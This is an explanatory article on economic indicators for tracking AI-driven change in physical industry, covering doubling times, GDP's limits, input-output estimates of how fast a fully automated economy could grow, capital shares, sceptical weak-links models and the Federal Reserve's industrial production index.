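# Indicators for Measuring the Pace of AI-Driven Change in Physical Industry and Infrastructure

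## What counts as physical change, and how its pace is expressed

Indicators of physical industry are regular measurements of what an economy makes, builds, powers and moves, such as factory output, freight, construction, electricity use and the number of robots at work. Statistical agencies, trade bodies and grid operators have compiled most of them for decades, chiefly to follow booms and recessions. Recently they have also become useful for tracking the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) on the physical world, because researchers disagree about what those effects will be and how soon they will come. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI systems and dextrous robots eventually to take over almost all skilled labour. Automated factories and robots could then build more of themselves at a rising rate without waiting for workers,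 a feedback loop they call an industrial explosion. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, automation also speeds up growth, but slowly, because people still perform some of the tasks and those tasks hold back the rest. As of July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of an AI-driven transformation in *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of twelve indicators that it updates monthly.

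The physical economy consists of the industries that extract, make, build, power and move material things, together with their machines and structures. It includes steel mills, railways and power stations, but not law firms, even though they buy electricity and office chairs from it.

### Build-out and transformation

AI can affect the physical economy in two ways that are easy to confuse in the statistics. Build-out is physical activity caused by demand for AI, such as constructing a data centre and producing the chips and electricity it needs. Transformation is a change in how fast or how cheaply industry produces physical things because AI does or directs the work. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) gives the example of the airline Qantas, which saves a significant amount of fuel by using AI to plan flight routes.

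If a country doubles its spending on data centres in a year, construction, orders for cement and transformers, and the power carried by the grid can all rise while crews pour concrete no faster than they did ten years ago. Evidence of transformation would be a change in measures such as labour hours per building or months from groundbreaking to completion, and it would have to appear in bridges and blocks of flats as well as in data centres. A build-out may even slow transformation for a while if data centres outbid other projects for electricians. Transformation can also make a physical total fall, as when Qantas burns less fuel.

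Official accounts are poor at separating the two. Coyle and Poquiz argue that when steam engines arrived, input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, would have shown more engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the factory system that connected them. Detecting that system would have required counting factories and urban textile workers.

The two are not independent, however. In the loop that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, factories make the chips that train the AI that controls the robots that build factories. Such a loop probably requires a build-out, so a stalled build-out would be evidence against it. A booming build-out is much weaker evidence for it, because people would build data centres in the same way even if AI did none of the construction work.

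### Stocks, flows and doubling times

A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment, such as the robots in use on 31 December. A flow is a quantity per period, such as the robots made during the year. If an industry starts with 1,000 robots, adds 100 a year and scraps none, the flow is constant, but the stock grows by 10% in the first year and 9.1% in the second. If it instead adds 105 in the second year, press reports of record installations can be true even though the stock grows more slowly than in the first year, by 9.5%. Levels and growth rates in general need the same care, because a country can produce a huge amount of steel without its output growing.

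*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives a simple formula relating the stock, flow and growth rate of robots. If *K* robots can each build *A* robots a year, and a share *s* of their capacity goes into building robots while the rest makes things for people, the flow of new robots is *sAK* a year. Dividing by the stock *K* gives a growth rate of *sA*, or *sA* − *d* if a fraction *d* wears out each year. With *A* = 0.5, *s* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.1, a stock of 1,000 robots gains 200 and loses 100 in a year, which is growth of 10%. A stock of a million would grow at the same rate. The rate rises only if robots become better at building robots, spend more of their capacity on building them, or last longer.

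Growth rates are hard to feel, and doubling times are easier. If a quantity grows continuously at rate *g*, it equals its starting value times *e*^(*gt*) after *t* years. Setting that factor equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.693 / *g*.

| Continuous growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 35 years | 1.2 |
| 10% | about 7 years | 2.7 |
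| 70% | about 1 year | about 1,100 |

Agencies usually publish growth from one year to the next, *r*, which converts to the continuous rate as *g* = ln(1 + *r*). The difference is negligible at 2% but matters at high rates. Continuous growth of 70% doubles a quantity in about a year, whereas a published annual rise of 70% corresponds to *g* = 0.53 and a doubling time of 1.3 years. Calculating a doubling time also assumes that the growth rate persists. If an industry shrinks by 10% in a recession and recovers fully the next year, its growth in the recovery year implies a doubling time of under seven years, even though it had no net growth over the two years.

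### Money, quantities and index numbers

Statisticians measure much of the physical economy in money. A nominal value is the amount buyers paid at the prices of the time. To get a real value, statisticians divide the nominal value by a deflator, a price index for the goods. If spending on machinery rises by 8% and machinery prices rise by 5%, the quantity has risen by about 2.9% (1.08 / 1.05 ≈ 1.029). Any error in the deflator carries over to the estimated quantity.

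Some series count tonnes, megawatt-hours or units shipped instead of money. These counts are easy to interpret, but they can be added up only within one kind of good, since adding a tonne of steel to a tonne of microchips doesn't give a useful total. To combine different goods, statisticians construct an index number, which sets some year at 100 and weights each good by its share of spending. The choice of weights can greatly affect the result. A reader's comment under the online essay *What do GDP growth curves really mean* quotes a 1995 article on why the US Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped using the prices of one fixed year. The bureau's growth estimates depended heavily on which year it picked, and the collapse of computer prices had made this worse, because each new computer was valued very highly at an early year's prices. The bureau moved to chain-weighting, which updates the weights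 continually.

### When a change becomes visible

Economists classify indicators by when they change. Orders for machine tools and building permits are leading indicators because they change before production does. Factory output is a coincident indicator, while productivity figures and employment patterns mostly lag. These labels depend on the event being tracked. For example, a robot order comes before the robot's use but after the AI research that made it worth buying. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, points out that firms may have to design products, test them and build factories before a new AI capability affects the world economy, which could take several years. His argument concerns GDP, but much of it also applies to physical measures such as tonnes and megawatts.

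Leading indicators give an earlier signal, but they record plans that people sometimes cancel. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab prefers direct measures of economic impact to what it calls more leading, speculative ones, accepting a later signal in exchange for a more reliable one.

Publication adds its own delay. If a figure appears six months after the period it describes, a quantity growing at 2% a year has grown another 1% by then, and one that doubles every year has grown another 41%. First estimates are also provisional. The US government publishes GDP about a month after each quarter ends and revises it repeatedly as more complete data arrive, so later revisions may erase a small upturn in the latest quarter. Updating categories takes even longer. Coyle and Poquiz expect conventional statistics to register an AI transformation only after long lags, because agencies must first revise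 their classifications, their data collection and even some of their concepts. Steam power and electricity also took decades to appear in official figures, as Coyle notes in *A world of abundance?*, a 2025 column in Arab News.

### GDP as a gauge

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a period. It is the obvious single measure of the pace of change, and many forecasts about AI use it. Its weakness as a gauge of physical growth comes from how statisticians compute real growth. Roughly, they weight the growth rate of each good's quantity by that good's share of spending, then add up the results.

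If manufactured goods take 20% of spending and grow by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 1%, real growth is 6.8%. If factory prices then fall faster than quantities rise, the share of spending on manufactured goods shrinks. Once that share reaches 2%, real growth is only 1.6%, even though factory output still grows by 30% a year. Economists call the general pattern Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors whose productivity improves slowly make up a growing share of the total. Jones and Tonetti's "weak links" rest on a related idea about slow tasks rather than slow sectors.

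New products can have the same effect even when growth in existing products doesn't slow. In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, whose supply grows by 1% a year. Food output still grows by 5% and people are better off for having music, but real GDP growth falls towards 1% as spending shifts to the quartets. Better surveys would not fix this, because Trammell shows that real GDP is a consistent measure of prosperity only if everyone has the same tastes and divides a large budget in the same proportions as a small one, which is plainly false. Even if machines automate everything, he thinks measured growth could be far above today's rate or below it, and his estimates imply about a one-in-four chance that it never exceeds ten times the current rate. He also sees a one-in-three chance that something in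 fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently holds GDP back before growth gets that high. Together, these estimates give about even odds that measured growth never exceeds ten times today's rate.

GDP is still a useful indicator. Trammell grants that it tracks prosperity well across countries at a given time, and within a country from one year to the next. Because it covers the whole economy, it offers some protection against mistaking a shift of resources into one industry for general growth. A large, sustained surge in GDP would also be hard to explain without AI. Kokotajlo considered other possible causes, including fusion power and space mining, and thought it unlikely that any would produce such a surge within twenty years. However, steady GDP figures are not reliable evidence that little is changing in the physical world.

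### Whether physical growth is easier to measure

MacAskill and Moorhouse define the industrial explosion as an expansion of manufactured goods, buildings and infrastructure, rather than growth in GDP or stock prices, and remark in a footnote that "physical growth is easier to measure". This is right for electricity or cement, since a megawatt-hour, for example, is the same amount of energy in 2026 as it was in 1926.

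Machines are harder to measure because when a new model is better than the old one at the same price, statisticians treat the improvement as a price cut, and the "real" quantity goes up. *Measuring Manufacturing* (Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon, 2015) shows how much this matters in the United States. In official figures, real manufacturing output grew by 3.6% a year from 1997 to 2007, faster than the economy as a whole. Without computers and electronic products, which made up only 10 to 13% of the sector, it grew by 1.2% a year. The official price index for microprocessors fell by 52% a year between 1997 and 2011. With a deflator like that, a plant with constant revenue would appear to double its output every year without making any more chips. Oregon had the fastest manufacturing growth of any state on this measure, at 15.1% a year, but only 1.1% without electronics. Few personal computers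 were assembled in the United States by the time the paper came out.

The error does not always run in that direction. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, found that producer and import price indices for durable goods rose 2.6 percentage points a year faster than consumer price indices. They infer that the producer and import indices miss many improvements in quality, and that official figures therefore understate productivity growth in durable-goods manufacturing by about 1.4 points a year. This inference assumes that the consumer indices are more accurate. Young (2025), in *Dark Matter*, found that growth is overstated in industries that use computers, by roughly 0.3 points for every percentage point of spending that goes on computer and electronic inputs. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since Atalay and colleagues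 also find a slight overstatement outside manufacturing. But errors of a point or more are as large as many of the growth rates being measured.

So the footnote holds for things that can be counted or weighed, but not for an index of real manufacturing output, which looks physical but is partly an estimate of quality. Simple counts miss improvements in quality, because a robot that does twice the work of its predecessor still counts as one robot. Where both kinds of series exist, it makes sense to read them together. Explosive growth in a physical quantity is not always worth detecting. Trammell imagines the oceans turning into orange juice, which would enormously raise an index calculated at old prices but leave the economy much as it was. Steel, power and machine tools are better things to watch because industry needs them to expand.

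### What makes an indicator good

A useful indicator should measure something physical, or at least have a known relationship to something physical, and it should come from a source with no stake in the result. A robot maker's announcement of its own production is less reliable than a customs record or an electricity meter, where a buyer and a seller with opposed interests both check the number. This matters more once investors or regulators act on a figure, because firms then have a reason to inflate it, for instance by counting deliveries to their own subsidiaries or broadening the definition of a robot.

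How often a data series needs to be published depends on the pace of change it is meant to measure. Annual data are enough for a quantity that doubles every 35 years. If the doubling time fell to one year, annual data would give only one reading per doubling, and each reading would be out of date by the time it was published.

The last requirement is a link to AI, stated in advance, that specifies which way the number should move and through what mechanism. The Stanford lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could rise or fall on the way to the same outcome. Machines might accumulate before automation raised output much, and later each machine might produce far more. (The lab dropped another candidate, the ease with which capital replaces labour, because timely estimates are hard to maintain.) Surveys of AI use so far do little to establish this link, because they typically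 record whether a firm has adopted AI but not how much it uses or for what. Coyle and Poquiz compare two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, in which 14% and 16% of firms in farming, mining, manufacturing and utilities were using or testing AI. National electricity output has a clear unit, is measured often and is hard to falsify, but it lacks a clear link to AI because hot summers, electric cars and new data centres all raise it.

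## How fast an automated economy could reproduce itself

Predicting which numbers AI should change, and by how much, requires some understanding of what limits physical production today. People who expect an industrial explosion start from the fact that factories can make machines but not workers. A country that doubles its stock of machine tools without finding more machinists gains little. If machines did all the work, that limit would disappear, and growth would depend on how long the existing machines and buildings took to duplicate themselves. Government statistics allow a rough estimate of that time, and the estimates so far are about a year.

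### Three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. A worker might wear a camera and a microphone so that the AI could watch the job and give advice. The AI would also replan the work of whole factories. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. To get this figure, they multiply a factor of about 2 for bringing average workers closer to the best, about 3 for doing the same with firms, and about 2 for moving office workers into manual jobs once AI has taken over their old ones. The factor for firms is probably generous, since a firm may lead because of its products or location, which better planning can't copy. In any case, the gain would come only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

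In the second stage, robots and other machines take over the physical work too. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, could reproduce itself without human labour by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The feedback loop closes only at this point. The third stage, nanotechnology, would use smaller machinery, which is quicker to build. Davidson and Hadshar cite fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks, as evidence that very short doubling times are possible. These examples are weak evidence about when anyone could build such machines, and no industrial statistic yet helps to answer that question.

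The first two stages would look different in the data. AI direction would raise output per worker while factories and building sites kept hiring, and the number of robots might hardly change. Autonomous production would reduce the share of human labour in industrial production.

Growth would also speed up once the loop had closed, because robots get cheaper as firms make more of them. From past cost declines in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, as it would if robots followed the whole economy's record, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The total would never exceed six years, however many doublings followed, though energy or land would run out long before then.

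### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

The first estimate compares what US manufacturing produces in a year with the capital it uses. In 2022 the sector's value added, meaning its sales minus its purchases from other firms, was $2.6 trillion, and its physical capital was worth $5.4 trillion. (The note gives both figures in billions, which must be an error, since all private plant and equipment in the United States is worth about $27 trillion. It also inverts the formula.) Dividing capital by value added gives 2.1 years, the time the sector would need to produce new capital worth as much as its existing stock. This calculation ignores compounding. If each new machine went to work immediately, the stock would grow at a rate of 2.6 / 5.4 =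 0.48 a year and double in 1.4 years, ignoring wear.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate by judgement. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the estimate. Including labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing capital, lengthens it too, but they think running factories day and night would more than offset this. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less.

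Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that cost assumes that the manufacturer can use existing factories and spread their cost over perhaps ten years. If the robot population had to double every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves in one year instead of ten, so they would add ten times as much to the price of each robot. Building factories in weeks would also cost far more than building them in a year or two. These extra costs shrink at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one or two years. They then lower it to about a year, guessing that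 half the present cost of a robot is human mental work that AI would do for almost nothing.

They rightly put less weight on this second method, because several of its inputs are guesses that are multiplied together. They also conclude less confidently than their headline suggests, estimating that the initial doubling time in practice would be "on the order of a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, while the stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

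Both estimates leave out the industries that supply manufacturing. A manufacturing sector cannot copy itself out of its own value added, because it needs ore, power, transport and buildings, and the industries that supply them need capital of their own. A proper calculation has to include the whole supply chain.

### The input-output calculation

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables for this purpose in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, and military planners then used the method to estimate how quickly industry could rearm. The US Census Bureau still surveys firms' purchases every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the results into tables. The tables take years to assemble, and the latest detailed set covers 2017.

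Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses that set, with 398 industries, to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it needed no workers. He assumes that every industry keeps its present production methods. Everything it makes in a year then has one of three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the annual output of each industry. *A* records the inputs that go into a dollar of each industry's output, such as the steel in a car. *B* records the capital goods (machines, vehicles and structures) that an industry must own to produce a dollar of output a year, and *D* records how much of this capital must be replaced as it wears out. If every industry grows at the rate *g*, its stock of capital goods must also grow at *g*, so new capital takes up *gBx* of output. The equation leaves nothing for people to consume. The largest *g* that satisfies it is called the Von Neumann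 growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it.

With a single industry the sum fits on one line. Suppose that a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs (*a* = 0.5), that producing a dollar a year requires 60 cents' worth of machines (*b* = 0.6 years), and that 8% of the machines wear out each year. Replacement costs 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.048, or about 5 cents. That leaves 45 cents for new machines, and

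*g* = (1 − 0.5 − 0.048) / 0.6 ≈ 0.75 a year,

a doubling time of about eleven months. If people instead consumed 44 of the 45.2 cents, the same industry with the same machines would grow by 2% a year. That is roughly why the calculation gives a result so far from ordinary experience. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Saving more would not help much as things stand, because the extra factories would have no one to staff them.

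With many industries, moving the first two terms to the left gives (*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*, where *I* is the identity matrix, and rearranging again gives

(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*Bx* = (1/*g*)*x*.

The product *Bx* is the capital that all the industries own. Multiplying it by the inverse matrix gives everything they would have to produce to make that capital again, including the steel in the machines, the coal used to make the steel and the upkeep of the mills. For one mix of industries, the one that grows fastest, this total is the same multiple of annual output in every industry. That multiple equals 1/*g* and is the dominant eigenvalue of the inverse matrix multiplied by *B*. It is the number of years of output the whole system needs to rebuild itself, a more careful version of Davidson and Hadshar's figure of 2.1 years.

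### What slows the loop

Binder first assumes that labour is free, then adds complications one at a time. The table gives his revised annual growth rates from May 2026 for three levels of capacity utilisation (actual output as a share of what existing plants could produce). In the "emergency" case, every plant runs around the clock except for normal maintenance.

| Added at each step | Present hours | Emergency | All 168 hours a week | Doubling time, emergency |
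|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 2.2 years |

He expects a robot economy to grow at a rate between the emergency case and the theoretical maximum. A continuous growth rate of 0.59 would appear in official figures as growth of about 80% a year, and 0.32 as about 38%.

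Binder's essay *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026) assumes that replacing workers costs little: a $30,000 robot body does the work of four people, and a $425,000 share of a data centre replaces the thinking of 130. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in these costs would not significantly affect growth, but in his own figures it lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from eleven months to a year and a half. Growth would still be very fast, but the effect is larger than the essay implies.

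Raw materials other than oil are a smaller obstacle than one might expect. To supply an economy ten times the size of today's, copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne and iron mines about 1.4 times as much. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. But building enough capital to quadruple the economy would largely exhaust oil reserves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues more broadly that producing thirty times today's GDP would take more of the resources now in use than the world has. That may well be true, but thirtyfold growth is almost five doublings, and even two or three doublings in a few years would be unprecedented.

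Binder's summary is not cautious enough about energy. The 0.70 in the third row is meant to cover a switch away from fossil fuels, but it is close to his rate for solar power without storage, 0.68. The rate is 0.45 with four hours of batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power, both before any lags. A reader of the post on the forum LessWrong objected that four hours of storage would not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. His August essay therefore puts the doubling time of an economy that gives up fossil fuels nearer to two years than to one.

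The time from groundbreaking to completion is one of the few everyday statistics that enter the growth rate directly. If an industry pays for a factory's materials half a year before the factory opens, it forgoes the compound growth those materials could have produced elsewhere. Each dollar of capital in use therefore ties up *e*^(*gτ*) dollars, where *τ* is the lag in years. In the one-industry example, a six-month lag on all machinery, including replacements, lowers *g* from 0.75 to about 0.55. Binder assumes an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Because materials arrive throughout a project and wait on average about half its length, a six-month lag corresponds to a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. With a lag of two years for structures and six months for equipment,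 the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46.

The last row of the table is the least certain because it depends on how much people choose to consume. Another reader of the post asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others replied that arms races have no natural limit, and Binder argues that countries and firms that reinvested little would quickly fall behind those that reinvested a lot. This is plausible for rival states but less obvious for an economy at peace, and Binder admits in the second part of the series that he has no good reason to trust any particular model of saving.

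A harder problem is that averages over 398 industries could hide a bottleneck within one of them. One example from the same forum discussion is the production of the most advanced chips, which depends on a few very complex machines with long delivery times. Binder doubts that chips would hold back growth, because they make up a small part of the capital required, but he had not examined the question in detail and conceded that a larger sector might contain a hidden bottleneck. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* observes that an unnoticed bottleneck may also have been slowing growth all along, in which case relieving it could bring more growth than anyone had expected.

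The result does not depend much on the choice of country. Using coarser data for 18 rich countries, Binder finds an average free-labour rate of 0.54 a year, with rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. These figures exclude Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data. He found no reliable data for China, which matters because so much of the world's manufacturing takes place there.

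### Which industries would swell first

The calculation also gives the mix of industries that grows fastest, which may be more useful for choosing indicators than the growth rate itself. Binder compares this mix with today's US economy.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at fastest growth | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 |
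| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6.4 |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 5.8 |
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4.1 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3.4 |
| Robots | – | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | – |

Binder warns against taking the shares literally, because prices would change a lot along the way, but the ranking is more robust. Robots and data centres, which attract most of the attention, together account for less than 2% of output, while machinery and metals account for 30%. This is another reason to treat a boom in data centres alone as weak evidence of an industrial explosion. If machinery and metals grew several times faster than everything else for years, that would be much harder to explain without automation, though a war could produce a similar pattern.

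In the second part of the series, Binder calculates the fastest route from the present US economy to this mix, assuming full automation from the first day and consumption held at today's level. Output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months because so little of the economy makes them now. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, take longest because power stations need a lot of capital and the economy already devotes much of its effort to energy. At present working hours, utility output doubles after 4.3 years and again after another 1.9. Round-the-clock operation shortens this to 2.4 and 1.4 years, but lags and ordinary saving lengthen the first doubling to four or five years in most of the cases he tries.

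Binder calls energy probably the best single proxy for the size of the economy, because everything requires it. But it would be a poor early warning, because electricity use might show nothing unusual for a year or two after machinery output started growing rapidly. The signal would then be strong, since a doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.

National totals could hide the start of the process for even longer. Binder also considers a simple case in which investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of GDP a year, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invest only 0.1%. But if the new sector grows at 0.6 a year and needs capital worth three years of its output, investing 0.1% of GDP a year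 would bring its output to only about 1% of the old economy's after five years. Statisticians would easily see a sector of that size in an index of machinery orders or in one region's accounts, but would hardly notice it in GDP.

### The share of human labour left in a supply chain

These growth rates apply only if machines do all the work, and no input-output table shows directly how close an industry is to that point. The closest measure is the network-adjusted capital share, one of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's twelve indicators. It is the share of each dollar spent on a good that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. Unlike an ordinary capital share, it includes income earned along the whole supply chain, not just in the industry that makes the good.

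Two industries are enough to show the difference. For every dollar of its output, industry 1 pays 30 cents to capital and 20 cents to labour, and spends 50 cents on goods from industry 2. Industry 2 pays 40 cents to capital and 40 cents to labour, and buys 20 cents' worth from industry 1. Each industry's adjusted share consists of its own payment to capital plus the capital income contained in what it buys:

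*s*₁ = 0.3 + 0.5*s*₂

*s*₂ = 0.4 + 0.2*s*₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *s*₁ = 0.5 + 0.1*s*₁, so *s*₁ = 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%. Industry 2's share is 51%. With many industries, the same reasoning gives *s* = (*I* − *Aᵀ*)⁻¹*k*, where *k* lists the direct payments to capital and *Aᵀ* is the input table with its rows and columns swapped.

If industry 1 automates all its jobs, the 20 cents that went to wages go to capital, and its ordinary capital share, measured against its own value added, rises from 60% to 100%. The adjusted share rises only to 0.7 / 0.9, or 78%, because industry 2 still employs people. It reaches 100% when industry 2 has automated its jobs too. The lab therefore treats an adjusted share of 100% as the sign of a complete self-replicating loop. It tracks the highest adjusted share in any industry, because a loop could close in one part of the economy while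 the rest still employed people. It also tracks the adjusted share in electronics. Neither was rising in July 2026.

A high capital share does not indicate how fast an economy can grow. If the single industry in the earlier example needed six dollars of machines per dollar of annual output instead of 60 cents, it would grow by only 0.3% a year even if all its income went to capital. The share also measures income rather than tasks, so a chip company that raises its prices and keeps the extra profit will increase its capital share without replacing any workers.

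The calculation as worked here also leaves out the wages of the people who build the machines, because national accounts treat a lathe that lasts for years as an investment, not an input. A group of factories could therefore show 100% while depending entirely on lathes that people make by hand. A closed loop would require shares near 100% among the makers of machinery and buildings too, which are the industries that grow most in Binder's model.

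### The case for slow growth

Most economists expect far slower growth. The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise the growth of total factor productivity (output growth that more labour and capital do not explain) by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and arrived at 0.7 points, which is still far smaller than Binder's figure. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumed that AI would stay at its 2023 abilities for ten years. If so, the two are answering different questions. Acemoglu forecasts a particular decade and rejects the premise that AI will take over most work within it, while Binder asks what would follow if it did.

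Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, offer a deeper objection, because it still applies when machines become extremely good at most things. They treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. A finished building needs wiring, and no quantity of free concrete will make up for a shortage of electricians. How far plenty in one task can make up for scarcity in another depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When it is below 1, every task is essential. If machines could do without limit all the tasks that now account for a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

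(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

Jones and Tonetti set *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise GDP by only 18% (strictly, the formula gives 19%). The gain rises steeply with *σ*, to 50% at 0.5 and more than 200% at 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which 5% of tasks always need a person. Their examples include rewiring a renovated house, running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a bad night. Unlimited automation of the other 95% multiplies output by 20^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)), or about 3.6. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

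Binder considers almost the same case and gets a very different answer. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone who had lost a job elsewhere could take up the remaining tasks. The answers differ mostly because the formula behind the 3.6 keeps the amount of work on the remaining tasks fixed, whereas Binder moves the whole workforce into them. Neither assumption is quite realistic. People do change jobs, but an accountant does not become an electrician in a month, and machines already do many of today's tasks, so there are fewer workers to move than the twentyfold figure requires. Even so, twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, so an economy that doubled every year and permanently needed people for 5% of tasks could look exactly like an industrial explosion for four years before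 it slowed down.

It also matters which tasks resist automation. Kindergartens and dementia care are a large part of what people value, and they may well hold back GDP, but Binder's loop requires only industries such as mining, metals, machining, construction and power. Rewiring a building is a better example for the sceptics, because construction makes up a fifth of his fastest-growing economy. If electricians, maintenance crews or the technicians who repair chip-making equipment proved very hard to replace, the objection would apply to the loop too.

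Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have since 1950, growth rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require a person. Much of this depends on the pace of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. They call this measurement "heroic" and their numbers preliminary. The past is also a limited guide because, in the slower simulation, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or never do.

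The two sides largely agree on what full automation would mean. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines do everything. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the theory, find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. Binder accepts that the economists may be right to expect only partial automation, and says that this is a claim about technology rather than economics. Jones and Tonetti reject the idea that the last essential tasks will be automated quickly. Binder doesn't think those tasks matter much to the industries that build machines, and he thinks a twentyfold larger economy would soon find a way to automate them. That last claim is a guess about future inventions, which his argument otherwise avoids. Grilo (2026), introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, fairly objects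 that the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

The weak-links model also implies that capital's share of national income is an ambiguous measure of automation. The share goes to 100% if machines eventually do everything, but Baumol's cost disease drives it towards zero if a few tasks always need people, because nearly all spending ends up going to the people who do them. A falling economy-wide share could therefore accompany very little automation or a great deal. The network-adjusted share within machinery, metals and construction has less of this problem, because higher pay for nurses and teachers barely affects the cost of a machine tool.

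## Factory output and freight

If automated factories began to multiply, output of machinery and metals should rise first. The main monthly record of such output in the United States is the industrial production index, which the Federal Reserve publishes in its G.17 statistical release. The index covers manufacturing, mining, and electric and gas utilities, but not construction or transport. Economists use it mostly to follow the business cycle, and some of its methods are better suited to that than to detecting automation.

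### How the Federal Reserve builds the index

The index combines 297 series for individual industries and products. Each series has an annual part and a monthly part, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production Methodology*. When a year's census data arrive, statisticians use them to calculate an industry's real output for that year. A monthly indicator supplies the movements within the year and extends the series through the months the annual data do not yet cover.

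Where possible, the monthly indicator is a physical count, such as tons of cement or barrels of fuel oil. Many goods have no such count. The Federal Reserve's *Industry Structure of Industrial Production* lists a trade association's count as the source for bricks, but only hours worked for pottery and plumbing fixtures. For goods without a count, statisticians multiply production workers' hours by an estimate of output per hour derived from past annual data. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production Explanatory Notes* gives the shares of the index by value added as 54% for product data and 44% for hours.

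To combine the series, the Federal Reserve weights each industry by its value added. Sales would count the same material several times. If a mine sells ore for $10, a mill turns it into $30 of steel and a carmaker turns the steel into a $100 product, sales add up to $140, but value added is $10 + $20 + $70 = $100. The growth factor from one month to the next is

√[ (Σ*I*ₘ*p*ₘ₋₁ / Σ*I*ₘ₋₁*p*ₘ₋₁) × (Σ*I*ₘ*p*ₘ / Σ*I*ₘ₋₁*p*ₘ) ]

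where *I* is an industry's output index, *p* is its value added per unit of output, and *m* is the month. The first ratio uses last month's weights and the second uses this month's. Suppose that brick output stays at 100 while chip output rises from 100 to 120, and that value added per unit stays at 1 for bricks but falls from 1 to 0.8 for chips. The two ratios are 1.10 and 1.089, so the index rises by 9.4%. An industry that grows quickly while its prices fall therefore gradually loses weight, as it does in GDP.

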